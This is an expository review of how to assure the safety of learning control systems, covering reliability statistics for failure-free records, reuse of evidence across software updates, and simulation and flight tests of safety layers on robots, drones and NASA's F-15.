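An assessor who treats miles as independent counts each one as new evidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examine what happens when the assessor isn't sure of independence. Their model adds a second unknown, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If this is higher than the overall failure probability, failures cluster and so do successes, and in the extreme case the first outcome repeats forever.

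Consider an emergency braking system. Before testing, the assessor is 75% confident that it fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000. The assessor also allows a 5% chance that outcomes are positively correlated. The worst prior gives that 5% to a system that falls just short of the claim and whose first outcome repeats forever. Such a system almost certainly starts with a success, so it passes a test of any length. After n demands without a failure, the confidence is approximately

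0.75e^(−n/100,000) / (0.75e^(−n/100,000) + 0.20e^(−n/10,000) + 0.05).

| Demands without a failure | Confidence if outcomes are certainly independent | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 35,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 200,000 | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 9% |

The last row is easier to understand in terms of expected failures. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands should fail about five times in 500,000, and the chance that it never fails is under 1%. A perfect record is therefore a reason to suspect that all the tests were easy or that the software that checks the results is missing failures. Neither problem would show up in the record.

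A few failures can remove this suspicion. A failure followed by a success shows that the first outcome doesn't repeat forever, so confidence can eventually approach 100% as further successes accumulate. A system with some failures can therefore end up with more support than one with none, but only after a very long record, because each failure greatly increases the amount of testing required.

Confidence also levels off, at about 94%, instead of collapsing if the assessor starts out 75% confident that the system has no faults and a failure probability of exactly zero. Salako and Zhao consider this belief plausible for a simple nuclear shutdown system but not for driving software that relies on machine learning. A small braking rule is probably closer to the shutdown system, which is another reason to keep the safety layer simple.

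These are worst cases, and an assessor can reduce the doubt by checking the test, for instance by planting known faults to see whether the checking software detects them. But the doubt has to become very small. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 tests without a failure support a limit of about 5 failures per 100,000 tests if outcomes are independent. A 0.35% doubt about independence raises that limit to 1 in 10.

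### What the record leaves out

A record can also mislead if it lacks detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. A coarse log contains only the number of failures, and a detailed one also contains their types.

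In the example, the assessor is 90% confident before operation that the monitor makes at most about one error in 10 billion decisions. The calculation gives the number of error-free decisions the assessor needs to be 95% confident in a given limit on the error rate. This number is the same for both logs as long as no errors occur, because there are no error types to record.

Suppose one error comes after about 900 billion correct decisions. To restore the earlier confidence, the assessor needs roughly another 10 billion correct decisions with the coarse log, or about 10 trillion with the detailed log. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each making ten decisions a second, would need about 12 days to reach the first number and 32 years to reach the second.

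Recording the type of each error makes the conclusion worse because the worst prior can then treat the types differently. Under that prior, good monitors may sometimes intervene unnecessarily but almost never miss a danger, so one missed danger is strong evidence that this monitor isn't a good one. If the log doesn't record the type, the assessor can't draw that conclusion, because the error might have been an unnecessary intervention. The 10 trillion figure assumes that each type of error has a probability of at least 1 in 10¹⁵. If the assessor can't rule out a probability of zero for one type, no amount of further operation restores the confidence.

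The infinite requirement depends on an extreme prior, and the error rates are illustrative. But the result shows that an assessment can be conservative given its data and still be too optimistic about the system. Salako and Muhammad propose correcting for coarse logs by calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest. For two failures, the assessor would consider two missed dangers, two unnecessary interventions, and one of each.

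Labelling an intervention as necessary or unnecessary requires simulating what would have happened without it, and Salako and Muhammad assume that the labels are correct. Their results apply only to the period between significant software updates.

### Whether the old record still counts

That restriction is serious for a system that learns. Suppose version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for the 95% claim, and the manufacturer then releases version B. The manufacturer could count A's miles as evidence for B in full, in part, or not at all.

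Miles driven before a software update arguably still count toward a car's safety record if the update changed only the performance controller. The verified safety layer may prevent so many of the controller's mistakes that the car's overall death rate stays roughly constant. Zhao and colleagues accept this only as a first approximation, because a new controller makes different mistakes and the safety layer may catch fewer of them.

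They therefore extend CBI to two versions and add one more belief, a confidence φ that B is no worse than A. With θ at 90% and φ at 99%, the worst prior has three parts:

- With a weight of 89%, both versions just meet the engineering goal.
- With a weight of 10%, both have a death rate just above the claimed limit.
- With a weight of 1%, A is almost perfect and B is just above the limit.

A's 69 million miles without a death cut the second weight from 10% to 4.7%, but they don't reduce the third, because an almost perfect A would have produced the same record. The two bad cases still total 5.7%, and 95% confidence requires a total of about 4.6%. B has to drive another 19 million miles without a death to make up the difference.

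| Treatment of A's 69 million miles | Belief about version B | New miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| Full reuse | Certainly no worse than A | 0 |
| Weighted reuse | 99% confidence that it is no worse than A | 19 million |
| Weighted reuse | 80% confidence that it is no worse than A | about 170 million |
| Full reset | 90% confidence that it meets the engineering goal | 69 million |
| Full reset | No stated belief (Kalra and Paddock's method) | 275 million |

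In the 80% row, using the old miles seems worse than discarding them because the two calculations rest on different assumptions. The full reset, which needs 69 million miles, assumes that the assessor is 90% confident in B itself. An assessor who knows only that B is probably no worse than A doesn't have that confidence, and one who does should include it in the calculation.

A longer record for A reduces the road miles B needs, but only up to a point. With φ at 99%, B would need none after about 93 million clean miles on A. But after many billions of miles, A's record is so good that it mainly supports the case in which A is almost perfect and B isn't, so the requirement for B rises again.

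The argument therefore depends heavily on the belief that B is no worse, which needs evidence of its own. A record of steady improvement isn't enough. Engineers can fit a reliability growth model to past failures and extrapolate the trend, but *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) cautions that such models can't be trusted in advance and are occasionally seriously wrong. Zhao and colleagues point out that a downward trend in failures doesn't mean every update is an improvement. If the latest update made the car much more dangerous, the model would not reflect this until the next failure. They suggest regression tests, simulation before release and limits on what training can change as better evidence.

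How much a record of safe operation proves about an updated system depends on what the update changed. If the update only increases the extra distance a vehicle leaves for braking, we can be close to 100% confident that the vehicle is no worse at stopping for a stationary obstacle. If the update lowers the disturbance bound, the old record was collected with a safety margin that the updated system no longer has.

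### Recent work on weighted reuse

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the same idea to a change of season. The same car, running the same software, moves from winter to summer driving, and adverse scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total. The assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90% confident that it fails no more often in summer than in winter. The claim is that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios.

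After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the reported confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. This is estimated to match the effect of about 120 more summer scenarios, so each winter scenario is worth roughly an eighth of a summer one. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse.

These figures look somewhat too high for a strict worst case. A prior that puts 80% weight on a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and 20% on a rate just above 1 in 1,000 is consistent with all the stated beliefs and gives 82.7% after the 200 summer scenarios alone, so the exchange rate of one to eight is better read as an illustration. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also leave software updates to future work. Updates are harder to assess because there is no record that shows in advance which new mistakes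 a retrained network will make, as weather records can show that summer has less rain.

Insurers have a similar problem because they must set a price for a new software version or city before it has much of a record. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats each software release as a sudden change in risk. The model estimates a crash rate from an overall average and separate effects for each city, each version, and each combination of the two. The combinations matter because software trained mostly in Phoenix may do worse on the denser streets of San Francisco.

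Each estimate is a compromise between a group's own record and the average across groups. In a simplified version of the model, a city with N crashes gives its own record a weight of

Nτ²/(Nτ² + 1),

where τ measures how much cities differ. More crashes or larger differences between cities both increase the weight. Jang applied the full model to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, and the weights came out between 0.12 and 0.46. If a city's own crash rate were twice the average, a weight of 0.46 would put the estimate 38% above average, and a weight of 0.12 only 9% above. Sharing evidence between groups in this way predicted crashes decisively better than treating each group separately.

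This is evidence against a full reset, at least for crashes in general. But Jang's method is designed to give the most accurate estimate, which is what an insurer needs, and an estimate can be accurate on average but too low for the one dangerous version. CBI is designed to give a claim that holds even if the assessor's unstated assumptions are unfavourable. Jang's data also consist mostly of crashes that are far more common than fatal ones, and a version could reduce minor collisions while making rare, severe ones more likely.

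Even with weighted reuse, evidence about deaths can accumulate too slowly to keep up with frequent updates. Jang cites Waymo's total of 170.7 million miles in four metropolitan areas by the end of 2025. The total for the same areas was about 263 million by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's later figures, an increase of roughly 15 million miles a month. At that rate, a version in service for one month would fall short of even the 19 million miles that the 99% belief requires.

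Small doubts also add up over a series of updates. If engineers are 99% confident that each of ten successive versions is no worse than the one before, their confidence that the tenth is no worse than the original could be as low as 90%. Under Zhao and colleagues' formula, counting the original's 69 million miles but none from the versions in between, the tenth version would then have to drive about 117 million miles without a death. At 15 million miles a month, it would have to stay unchanged for almost eight months.

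## Simulation experiments

It may take years of operating a fleet to show that one software version is safer than another. A simulator can run thousands of trials from identical starting points without injuring anyone, so researchers usually start there when testing safety layers that learn.

### Adjusting caution among recorded pedestrians

Lekeufack and colleagues tested their update rule, which adjusts a caution parameter after each observed loss, on a simulated robot crossing a crowded scene. The pedestrians followed paths recorded in the Stanford Drone Dataset, a collection of videos of real people. At every time step, a learned model predicted where the pedestrians would go next, and the robot planned a new path. The caution parameter determined how heavily the planner weighted distance from people relative to progress toward the goal. The target was an average distance of at least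 2 m from the nearest person.

The main comparison was with a planner that used adaptive conformal inference to put a prediction set around each pedestrian's future position, then avoided those sets.

| Planner | Step size | Time to goal | Closest approach | Average distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | none | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | 4.1 m | Yes |
| Prediction sets | 0 to 0.1 | 24.7–27.2 s | 0.08–0.80 m | 4.6–5.2 m | Yes, in all three runs |
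| Conformal controller | 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | 3.3 m | Yes |
| Conformal controller | 100 to 1,000 | 16.2–17.4 s | 1.12–1.27 m | 3.6–4.0 m | No |
| Fixed high caution | none | Never arrived | 2.27 m | 6.3 m | No |

The prediction-set planner was slow because it widened its sets after any wrong prediction, even one about a pedestrian far from the robot's path. Sometimes the sets left no free path, so the robot stopped and people walked into it. Real pedestrians would probably have stepped around it, but recorded ones can't, so the simulation may exaggerate how dangerous it is to stop.

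The guarantee covers average distance and does little to prevent collisions. The planner that ignored people kept an average distance of 4.1 m, about twice the target, and still hit someone. The conformal controller met the target at every step size, even the one at which it collided. It avoided collisions at the larger step sizes because it reacted faster, but engineers can't use the theorem to work out how large a step size they need. The trial used only one scene, with one start and one goal.

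The second test suits the method better, because the average failure rate is what matters in a factory. A simulated robot picks items from a conveyor belt, and the caution parameter λ is the belt's speed, from 0 to 1. At speed λ, the robot attempts an average of 10√λ grasps per time step, and each fails with probability 0.2λ. The target of 5% failed grasps therefore corresponds to a speed of 0.25, but the controller has no access to either formula.

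Across 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps, the controller's average failure rate never exceeded the 5% target, and it did as well as a controller that knew the right speed in advance. Two standard trial-and-error algorithms exceeded the target. Meeting the target reduces output from 8 successful grasps per step at full speed to about 4.75 at a speed of 0.25. The simulated factory is an easy case because slower is always safer and the failure probability at a given speed never changes.

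### Neural Simplex

While the conformal controller changes one number, *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) retrains the whole performance controller, a neural network, as the machine operates. In early versions of the Simplex architecture, the backup controller kept control after a handover until someone re-enabled the performance controller. Neural Simplex corrects the behavior that caused the handover, then returns control automatically.

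As in other Simplex designs, the backup controller takes over when a command would lead to a state from which it can't guarantee safety. The machine never executes this command, but the software stores it as a training sample with a large penalty.

While the backup controller drives, the performance controller continues to propose commands in "shadow mode". The software calculates where each command would have led and how much reward it would have earned, and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses these samples to update the network at every step.

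Control returns to the retrained network when a simulation predicts that the network won't trigger another handover for a set number of steps. A simpler rule returns control once the machine is far enough from the boundary. A poor return rule could make the two controllers alternate too often, but it couldn't make the machine unsafe, because the decision rule still checks every command.

Phan and colleagues compared training a network on the backup controller's commands, which are known to be safe, with training it on its own commands and penalising its mistakes. They used a simulated inverted pendulum, with two learning algorithms and a million training steps each, and tested each network from 1,000 starting points. The networks trained on the backup's commands proposed an unrecoverable command in every test, after about 15 steps on average. They were trained only on the replacement commands,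 so they didn't learn which of their own commands were wrong. The networks trained on their own penalised mistakes never proposed an unrecoverable command in 500 steps.

In the main experiment, a simulated rover with 32 distance sensors and a top speed of 0.8 m/s drove through a field of 12 obstacles. Its backup controller braked at 1.6 m/s², which stopped the rover from top speed in 0.2 m, and had to stop it at least 0.2 m from any obstacle. After five million steps of initial training, the rover made 10,000 trips. The backup controller took over in 456 of them, which led to about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then tested successive versions of the network without the safety layer, using the same 1,000 starting points, and ended a trip whenever the network output an unrecoverable command.

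| Retraining updates | Unrecoverable command | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than another three million samples of ordinary training, probably because they concentrated on situations in which the rover got into trouble. Progress was uneven, though, and more trips ran out of time after 20,000 and 50,000 updates than before retraining. The obstacles also stayed in the same places throughout training and testing, so the network may partly have learned the layout of that field.

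The other main test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which has to keep blood glucose between 4 and 11 mmol/L. Its backup controller can only switch off the insulin pump, since no controller can remove insulin already delivered. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network, and 250 of the first 400 runs led to a handover, but none of the remaining 9,600 did. In separate tests from 1,000 starting points, the original network reached an unrecoverable state every time and the retrained one never did. The improvement is large partly because the original network performed so poorly.

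Neural Simplex avoids the problem of hidden outcomes by calculating what a rejected command would have done. But it uses the same model for this as the decision rule, and it assumes that the controllers can observe the machine's full state. If the rover could brake at only 0.7 m/s², it would need 0.46 m to stop from top speed, but the decision rule would let it come within 0.41 m of an obstacle before braking, so it would crash. Retraining wouldn't correct this, because the network would learn from penalties based on the same false braking figure.

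### Preserving earlier successes

The rover's extra timeouts illustrate how a controller can lose some abilities when retraining gives it others. *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* (2026) checks each update much more strictly, accepting a new recovery skill only if the updated controller can perform it and still reproduces every protected earlier success exactly.

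Freezing the old skills isn't enough, because adding a new skill could change which skill the controller's selector chooses in a situation that an old skill already handled.

In tests on two systems, the controllers gained new recoveries without losing any of the original controller's successes. However, they gave up 33 recoveries to preserve eight protected conditions. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious each failure would be, which the counts don't measure. The test also requires conditions that repeat exactly, which are easy to arrange in a simulator but nearly impossible on a road.

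### Interventions that grow with risk

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* that abrupt handovers to a backup controller interfere with learning. When the backup controller takes over, many different proposed commands lead to the same executed command, so the learning algorithm can't distinguish better proposals from worse ones.

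Their method, AutoSafe, blends the two controllers' commands instead:

executed command = (1 − w) × performance command + w × backup command.

The weight w depends on a safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the safety envelope and 0 at its boundary:

w = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1)/(e^p − 1).

The number p determines how late the intervention starts. Halfway to the boundary, w is 0.38 if p is 1 but 0.08 if p is 5. In the braking example, if the performance controller commands a constant speed and the backup controller commands braking at 5 m/s², the vehicle would brake at 1.9 m/s² with p at 1 and at 0.4 m/s² with p at 5. At the boundary, w is 1 for any p, so the backup controller has full control.

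Blending also reduces the random variation that a learning controller adds to its commands in order to explore. If w is 0.8, only a fifth of that variation remains, so the machine experiments less as it gets closer to danger.

To test whether abrupt handovers impede learning, Cao and colleagues used a simulated cart that balances a pole. In three separate tasks, the system had to hold the cart at the center, 10 cm from it, or 20 cm from it, but the backup controller always returned the cart to the center. With abrupt handovers, the system stopped improving on the two off-center tasks after about 20,000 steps, and the backup controller kept intervening. With blending, the system relied on the backup controller less and less.

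They also compared AutoSafe with seven other methods on four simulated tasks. One was a Simplex safety layer based partly on Phan and colleagues' 2019 design. The table gives average scores (higher is better) and average safety violations over five training runs.

| Task | Simplex score | Simplex violations | AutoSafe score | AutoSafe violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 385 | 0 | 478 | 0 |
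| Glucose control | −124 | 0 | −131 | 0 |
| Quadrotor | 18 | 50 | 741 | 0 |
| Four-legged robot | 1,881 | 0.2 | 2,015 | 0 |

AutoSafe and Simplex differ greatly only on the quadrotor. Simplex scored slightly better on glucose control, and scores for the four-legged robot varied so much between runs that the gap could be due to chance. Simplex's 50 quadrotor violations are surprising because its backup controller was supposed to be safe. They suggest that the model behind its guarantee didn't fully match the simulator. AutoSafe may have avoided these violations by intervening before the quadrotor reached states where the mismatch mattered.

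The system learns p together with the performance controller. When the backup controller interfered with the task, the system learned to raise p so that the backup controller intervened later. This is acceptable only because the backup controller always has full control at the boundary, and learning cannot change this rule. AdaLam, another method in the comparison, also learns a blending weight but has no such rule, and it averaged about 47,000 violations on the quadrotor.

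### Shields that adapt to hidden changes

AutoSafe and Neural Simplex keep the risk model fixed. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to properties that the machine can't measure directly, such as friction or its own mass.

Before deployment, researchers train a set of neural networks that each represent one typical pattern of motion. During operation, the software predicts the next state as a weighted sum of these patterns, using the weights that best fit recent movements. On a slippery floor, for example, patterns with long slides would receive more weight. Updating the weights requires only a small calculation, so the system can adapt without retraining any network.

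The shield does nothing while the robot is far from any hazard. Near one, it samples several commands from the performance controller and predicts where each would lead. It subtracts an error margin from each command's safety score, using adaptive conformal inference to adjust the margin to recent prediction errors, and then chooses at random among the commands with the best remaining scores. The shield has no verified backup controller, so if no command is safe enough, it takes the one with the highest score.

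Their theorem shows what this omission costs. Suppose the error margin is too small on a fraction δ of steps, and the shield finds no safe command on a fraction q. The long-run rate of violations is then at most

δ + q(1 − δ).

The bound is 6.9% when δ is 2%, as in the experiments, and q is 5%. Even if a safe command always existed, the bound would allow 20 violations in 1,000 steps.

Kwon and colleagues tested two simulated robots on four tasks, such as pushing an object past obstacles. Gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping changed between episodes, with settings from 0.3 to 1.7 in training. Further tests used settings from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added more obstacles. The adaptive system had to infer these values, while the six competing algorithms received them directly. It achieved a better balance between task reward and violations than they did, both in training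 and outside the training range. Part of this advantage came from a training method that steers the performance controller away from risky actions, since the shield did less well without it.

The shield's full check ran on 7% to 29% of steps, and episodes took 5% to 45% longer to compute. The prediction networks also needed a million recorded movements in advance. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if those records cover extreme conditions poorly. Feng and colleagues' proofs don't require such records, but an expert must first write the equations of motion.

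### Barrier controllers with online networks

A barrier function is a number h that is positive while the machine is safe and negative once it isn't. A barrier controller executes the command closest to the desired one that doesn't let h fall too quickly. A simple rule lets h fall by at most γh per second. If h is the distance to an obstacle in meters and γ is 0.5, the machine may approach at up to 3 m/s from 6 m away but only 0.5 m/s from 1 m away.

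The rule uses a model to predict how a command will change h, so an error in the model can make it fail. An adaptive controller can estimate the error, but it must also allow for mistakes in its estimate. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) demonstrates this with a simulated system that starts outside its safe set. When the controller included a margin for the remaining error, the system entered the safe set after 0.53 seconds and stayed there. Without the margin, the system entered after 0.71 seconds but left again, and it ended the five-second run further outside the set than it had started.

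*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to learn the model's error during operation. Learning is too slow for the control loop, so three processes run at different speeds. The controller issues 100 commands a second, the software recalculates the error margin 10 times a second, and a newly trained network arrives twice a second. A vehicle at 10 m/s would travel 10 cm between commands, 1 m between margin updates and 5 m between network updates.

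In the meantime, the margin has to compensate for the network's errors. When a new network arrives, the software discards the old error measurements and collects new ones, so it tests each network on data it wasn't trained on. The software gives recent errors more weight than older ones.

In simulation, a robot tried to follow a circle that lay inside a forbidden sphere, so the safety layer had to intervene throughout. An unknown force alternately pulled it toward the sphere and pushed it away. The results are averages over ten trials.

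| Controller | Time in violation | Average distance from the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case barrier, no learned model | 0% | 1.59 m |
| Earlier adaptive barrier, tuned by hand | 42.5% | 0.28 m |
| Neural Barriers, approximate margin | 0% | 0.36 m |
| Neural Barriers, proven margin | 0% | 2.62 m |

The approximate margin gave the best result. It estimates the true error from differences between successive measured states, so its validity depends on the quality of that estimate. The proven margin avoids this approximation but needs limits on how quickly the disturbance and the robot's state can change, and in this experiment it lost most of the benefit of learning. It made the robot more cautious than the controller that learned nothing. With a steady pull or push, the robot was less cautious than with that controller, but it still kept several times as far away as with the approximate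 margin.

Pan and colleagues set the confidence level at only 60% because a higher level made the robot too cautious at the start. Across six test settings, the approximate margin covered the true error 57% to 67% of the time, and coverage was poor for roughly the first ten seconds. The robot never entered a forbidden region in any of these settings. However, an error larger than the margin doesn't necessarily cause a violation, so the absence of violations doesn't confirm that the margin was adequate.

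### When the safety layer interrupts a recovery

A safety layer may take over before an adaptive controller has had time to adapt. If a fault reverses one of a spacecraft's actuators, for example, the controller's first corrections make the rotation worse, until it infers the fault and reverses its commands. A safety layer that monitors only the rotation would take over just before the controller recovered.

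Whether this matters depends on when the safety layer returns control. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched layers, which release control as soon as the danger condition ends, from latched ones, which keep control until a separate condition is met. That condition may be a fixed time, a particular state of the machine or a human decision. With a latched layer, one early intervention can keep a capable controller from acting for a long time.

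Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, found this problem in a simulated spacecraft and addressed it with a recovery-deadline certificate. The safety layer gives the controller a deadline to recover and intervenes only if the controller misses it. The deadline is set by split conformal prediction, using a separate sample of past cases. With 99 recorded recoveries and a 95% target, for example, the deadline would be the 95th shortest recovery time. A new recovery from the same distribution would meet it with at least 95% probability.

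With the certificate, the controller remained 94.5% autonomous, and the safety layer still caught cases in which the controller failed to recover. The controller itself recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator and 94.4% of faults that changed an actuator's strength. A conventional controller that didn't account for faults recovered from none, and the best classical adaptive method recovered from 55% of the strength faults.

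Those figures cover faults within the range used in training. Beyond that range, a retrained controller recovered only 57% to 67% of the time, and training on four times as much data from the original range made the controller perform worse. Training on a broader range of faults helped more than adding examples of familiar ones. The deadline has the same weakness, since recovery times from familiar faults provide little information about recovery times from unfamiliar ones.

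Waiting must also be safe. A slowly turning spacecraft may have seconds to spare, but the braking vehicle loses a metre of stopping distance for every tenth of a second it waits. If it is already 16.7 m from the obstacle, the deadline must be zero to keep it within its safety envelope.

*RAYA* (2026) describes a planner designed to avoid late interventions altogether. A learned model predicts the smallest safety margin the machine would reach during a recovery, and the planner uses this prediction when choosing a command. As the predicted margin shrinks, the planner tightens its constraints and gives less weight to the task. The study tested each controller in 7,200 simulated quadrotor and vehicle episodes.

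### How far simulated results carry

Simulation is most convincing when it exposes a failure, such as the robot's collision with a recorded pedestrian. Comparisons are also fairly informative, because two controllers can be tested from the same starting point and under the same disturbance. The robot with a fixed form of adaptation spends 42.5% of its time in a forbidden region, while the one with a neural network spends none, and this difference is unlikely to be due to luck.

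Simulated trials without a failure are limited evidence that a system is safe. Even if Pan and colleagues' ten trials in a given setting were independent, ten successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%. With 7,200 episodes and no failures, the upper limit would be about 0.04%. Both figures apply only to the simulated conditions, and running more episodes doesn't reveal the effects of a brake delay or a kind of pedestrian that the simulator leaves out.

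*Towards Safe World Models* argues that guarantees proved for a simplified model, guarantees under bounded disturbances and hardware results should not all be called simply "safe". It recommends that evaluations report delays, false alarms, safety margins and successful recoveries alongside task success. By that standard, counting violations is not enough even in simulation, because a robot can avoid every violation by stopping whenever it is uncertain.

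Cao and colleagues also tested AutoSafe on a physical cart and pole. A small on-board computer ran AutoSafe 50 times a second, while a separate workstation trained the network and periodically sent new parameters. In three runs, the system improved at the task and gradually relied less on the backup controller while operating safely. The test exposed the safety layer to real friction and sensor noise, but engineers understand the dynamics of a cart and pole unusually well.

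## Experiments on aircraft and drones

Flight tests expose a learning controller to forces that simulators leave out. In the tests below, a small drone recomputed its safety envelope while flying, whereas the controllers on two NASA fighter jets adapted within fixed limits with a pilot on board.

### A drone that recomputed its envelope

Fisac and colleagues tested their method for learning the disturbance bound on quadrotors (drones with four rotors) in a room where cameras tracked each drone's position. The drone had to follow a changing target height without touching the floor or rising above 2.8 m. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the controller for vertical flight, and the safety layer overrode that controller at the boundary of the safety envelope.

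In one experiment, the performance controller started with every weight at zero, so the drone fell. The safety layer applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. The safety layer kept intervening for most of the next 40 seconds, but then the performance controller learned to climb. After a minute, the drone roughly followed a target height that alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m, and the safety layer intervened only during fast descents. The drone never crashed, although the frequent interventions slowed its learning.

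The envelope stayed fixed in that test, with a disturbance bound of 1.5 m/s². In the next test, the drone updated the envelope. After ten seconds of flight, the computer estimated a new bound from the data and took about two seconds to compute a new envelope, which was too permissive. The drone soon measured disturbances close to the new bound, so the confidence check switched control to the backup controller, which repeatedly kept the drone away from the floor. A third envelope, based on 20 seconds of data, was larger than the first but smaller than the second, and the confidence check didn't intervene again.

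The last experiment tested the confidence check against a strong disturbance. A lighter drone flew with a fixed bound of 2 m/s², which more than covered its model's usual errors. After about 45 seconds, the researchers switched on a fan on the floor that blew at the drone from the side. As the drone tried to hold its position, its vertical motion changed in ways the model didn't include. Without the check, the drone hit the floor repeatedly, although the rest of the safety layer was working. With the check, it detected the mismatch, retreated upward and avoided the area near the floor for the rest of the flight.

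The set-up favoured the check in one respect, because the fan's effect grew as the drone descended and the drone could measure it while there was still room to climb. A sudden gust just above the floor would have given less warning. Fisac and colleagues also turned off the system that recomputes the envelope, so the test doesn't show whether a drone that had already reduced its bound would have escaped.

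### An F-15 network that learned without flying

NASA's F-15 Intelligent Flight Control System project aimed to keep a damaged aircraft controllable. It used a heavily modified F-15 with canards, which are small wings ahead of the main ones. The project tested two generations of neural network. *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) reports on the first.

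In the summer of 2003, this network learned during flight but didn't send its corrections to the controller. An algorithm estimated how the aircraft responded to its control surfaces and to changes in angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. The network used these estimates to learn corrections to the existing aerodynamic model, and the aircraft recorded them and sent them to the ground. Simplex used the same precaution when it ran a new module on live data before giving it control.

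Engineers had trained the aircraft's original model on data for square engine nozzles, but the aircraft had round ones. They noticed the mistake only after flights in 1999, and later decided to leave it in place to test whether the network could find it. During a 15-second automated manoeuvre, the algorithm changed one important number, the effect of angle of attack on the force that pitches the nose up or down, by more than half. That correction was 0.0025, and a second manoeuvre gave 0.0024. Some other corrections were less repeatable, and one rose from 0.0017 to 0.0030.

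When engineers put the corrections into a simulator, the predicted pilot rating improved by more than two points on a ten-point scale. This result is promising, but no pilot flew the aircraft with the corrections in these tests. The engineers had also reduced the number of quantities the algorithm estimated from 26 to 13. Pilots tend to move several control surfaces together, which makes it hard to attribute the aircraft's response to any one of them.

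### Limits around the second network

The second-generation network did help fly the aircraft. It compared the aircraft's motion with that of an ideal reference model and adjusted its weights to reduce the difference, without identifying what had gone wrong.

Larson, Burken and colleagues describe the limits placed on an adaptive controller's network in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*. The network ran on a single computer with no redundancy, so one fault could produce an extreme command. The main flight computers therefore monitored the aircraft's speed, angles, accelerations and altitude. If any value left its permitted range (15,000 to 35,000 feet for altitude), they disengaged the network and returned to the conventional controller.

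Simulation showed that this wasn't enough. When the engineers simulated a runaway pitch-up command, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar test with a runaway roll command, the monitor never triggered, because sideways acceleration stayed just within its limit.

The engineers therefore added a "floating limiter", which monitors the command instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. It surrounds the network's command with a window that slowly follows it. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the control surfaces can move. If the command keeps going in one direction, it reaches the edge, and the limiter slows it down and pauses the network's learning. The pause is sensible because the network might otherwise respond to an error that the limiter caused. In pitch, the limiter disengages the network if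 the command stays at the edge for a tenth of a second. With the limiter, the simulated runaway command produced a peak of only about 2.3 g.

Before each type of test flight, the engineers simulated the manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting a runaway command half a second later in each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. If the load on any part of the aircraft exceeded 80% of its design limit, they didn't fly that test unless further analysis cleared it. In a few simulations of the largest failures, the limiter was too strict and disengaged the network almost as soon as the network engaged. An adaptive controller has to make its largest corrections after a severe failure, and these can look like a runaway command.

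### A frozen tail surface

In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report what happened when the flight computers froze the left half of the horizontal tail. The two halves normally move together to pitch the aircraft and in opposite directions to roll it. With one half frozen, pulling back on the stick produced only half the normal pitching force and also made the aircraft roll.

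Two test pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft and rated how well they could hold their position. On the scale they used, 1 is best and ratings below 4 are good. Both pilots gave the undamaged aircraft a 2.

| Position of the frozen surface | Pilot A, no adaptation | Pilot A, with adaptation | Pilot B, no adaptation | Pilot B, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its normal position | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
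| 2° away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
| 4° away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 for both |

Adaptation often made the aircraft respond better in pitch. In Pilot A's flight with the surface 2° away, it also reduced the unwanted roll by about 30%. But in two of Pilot B's flights it caused a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's mistimed corrections keep the aircraft rolling back and forth.

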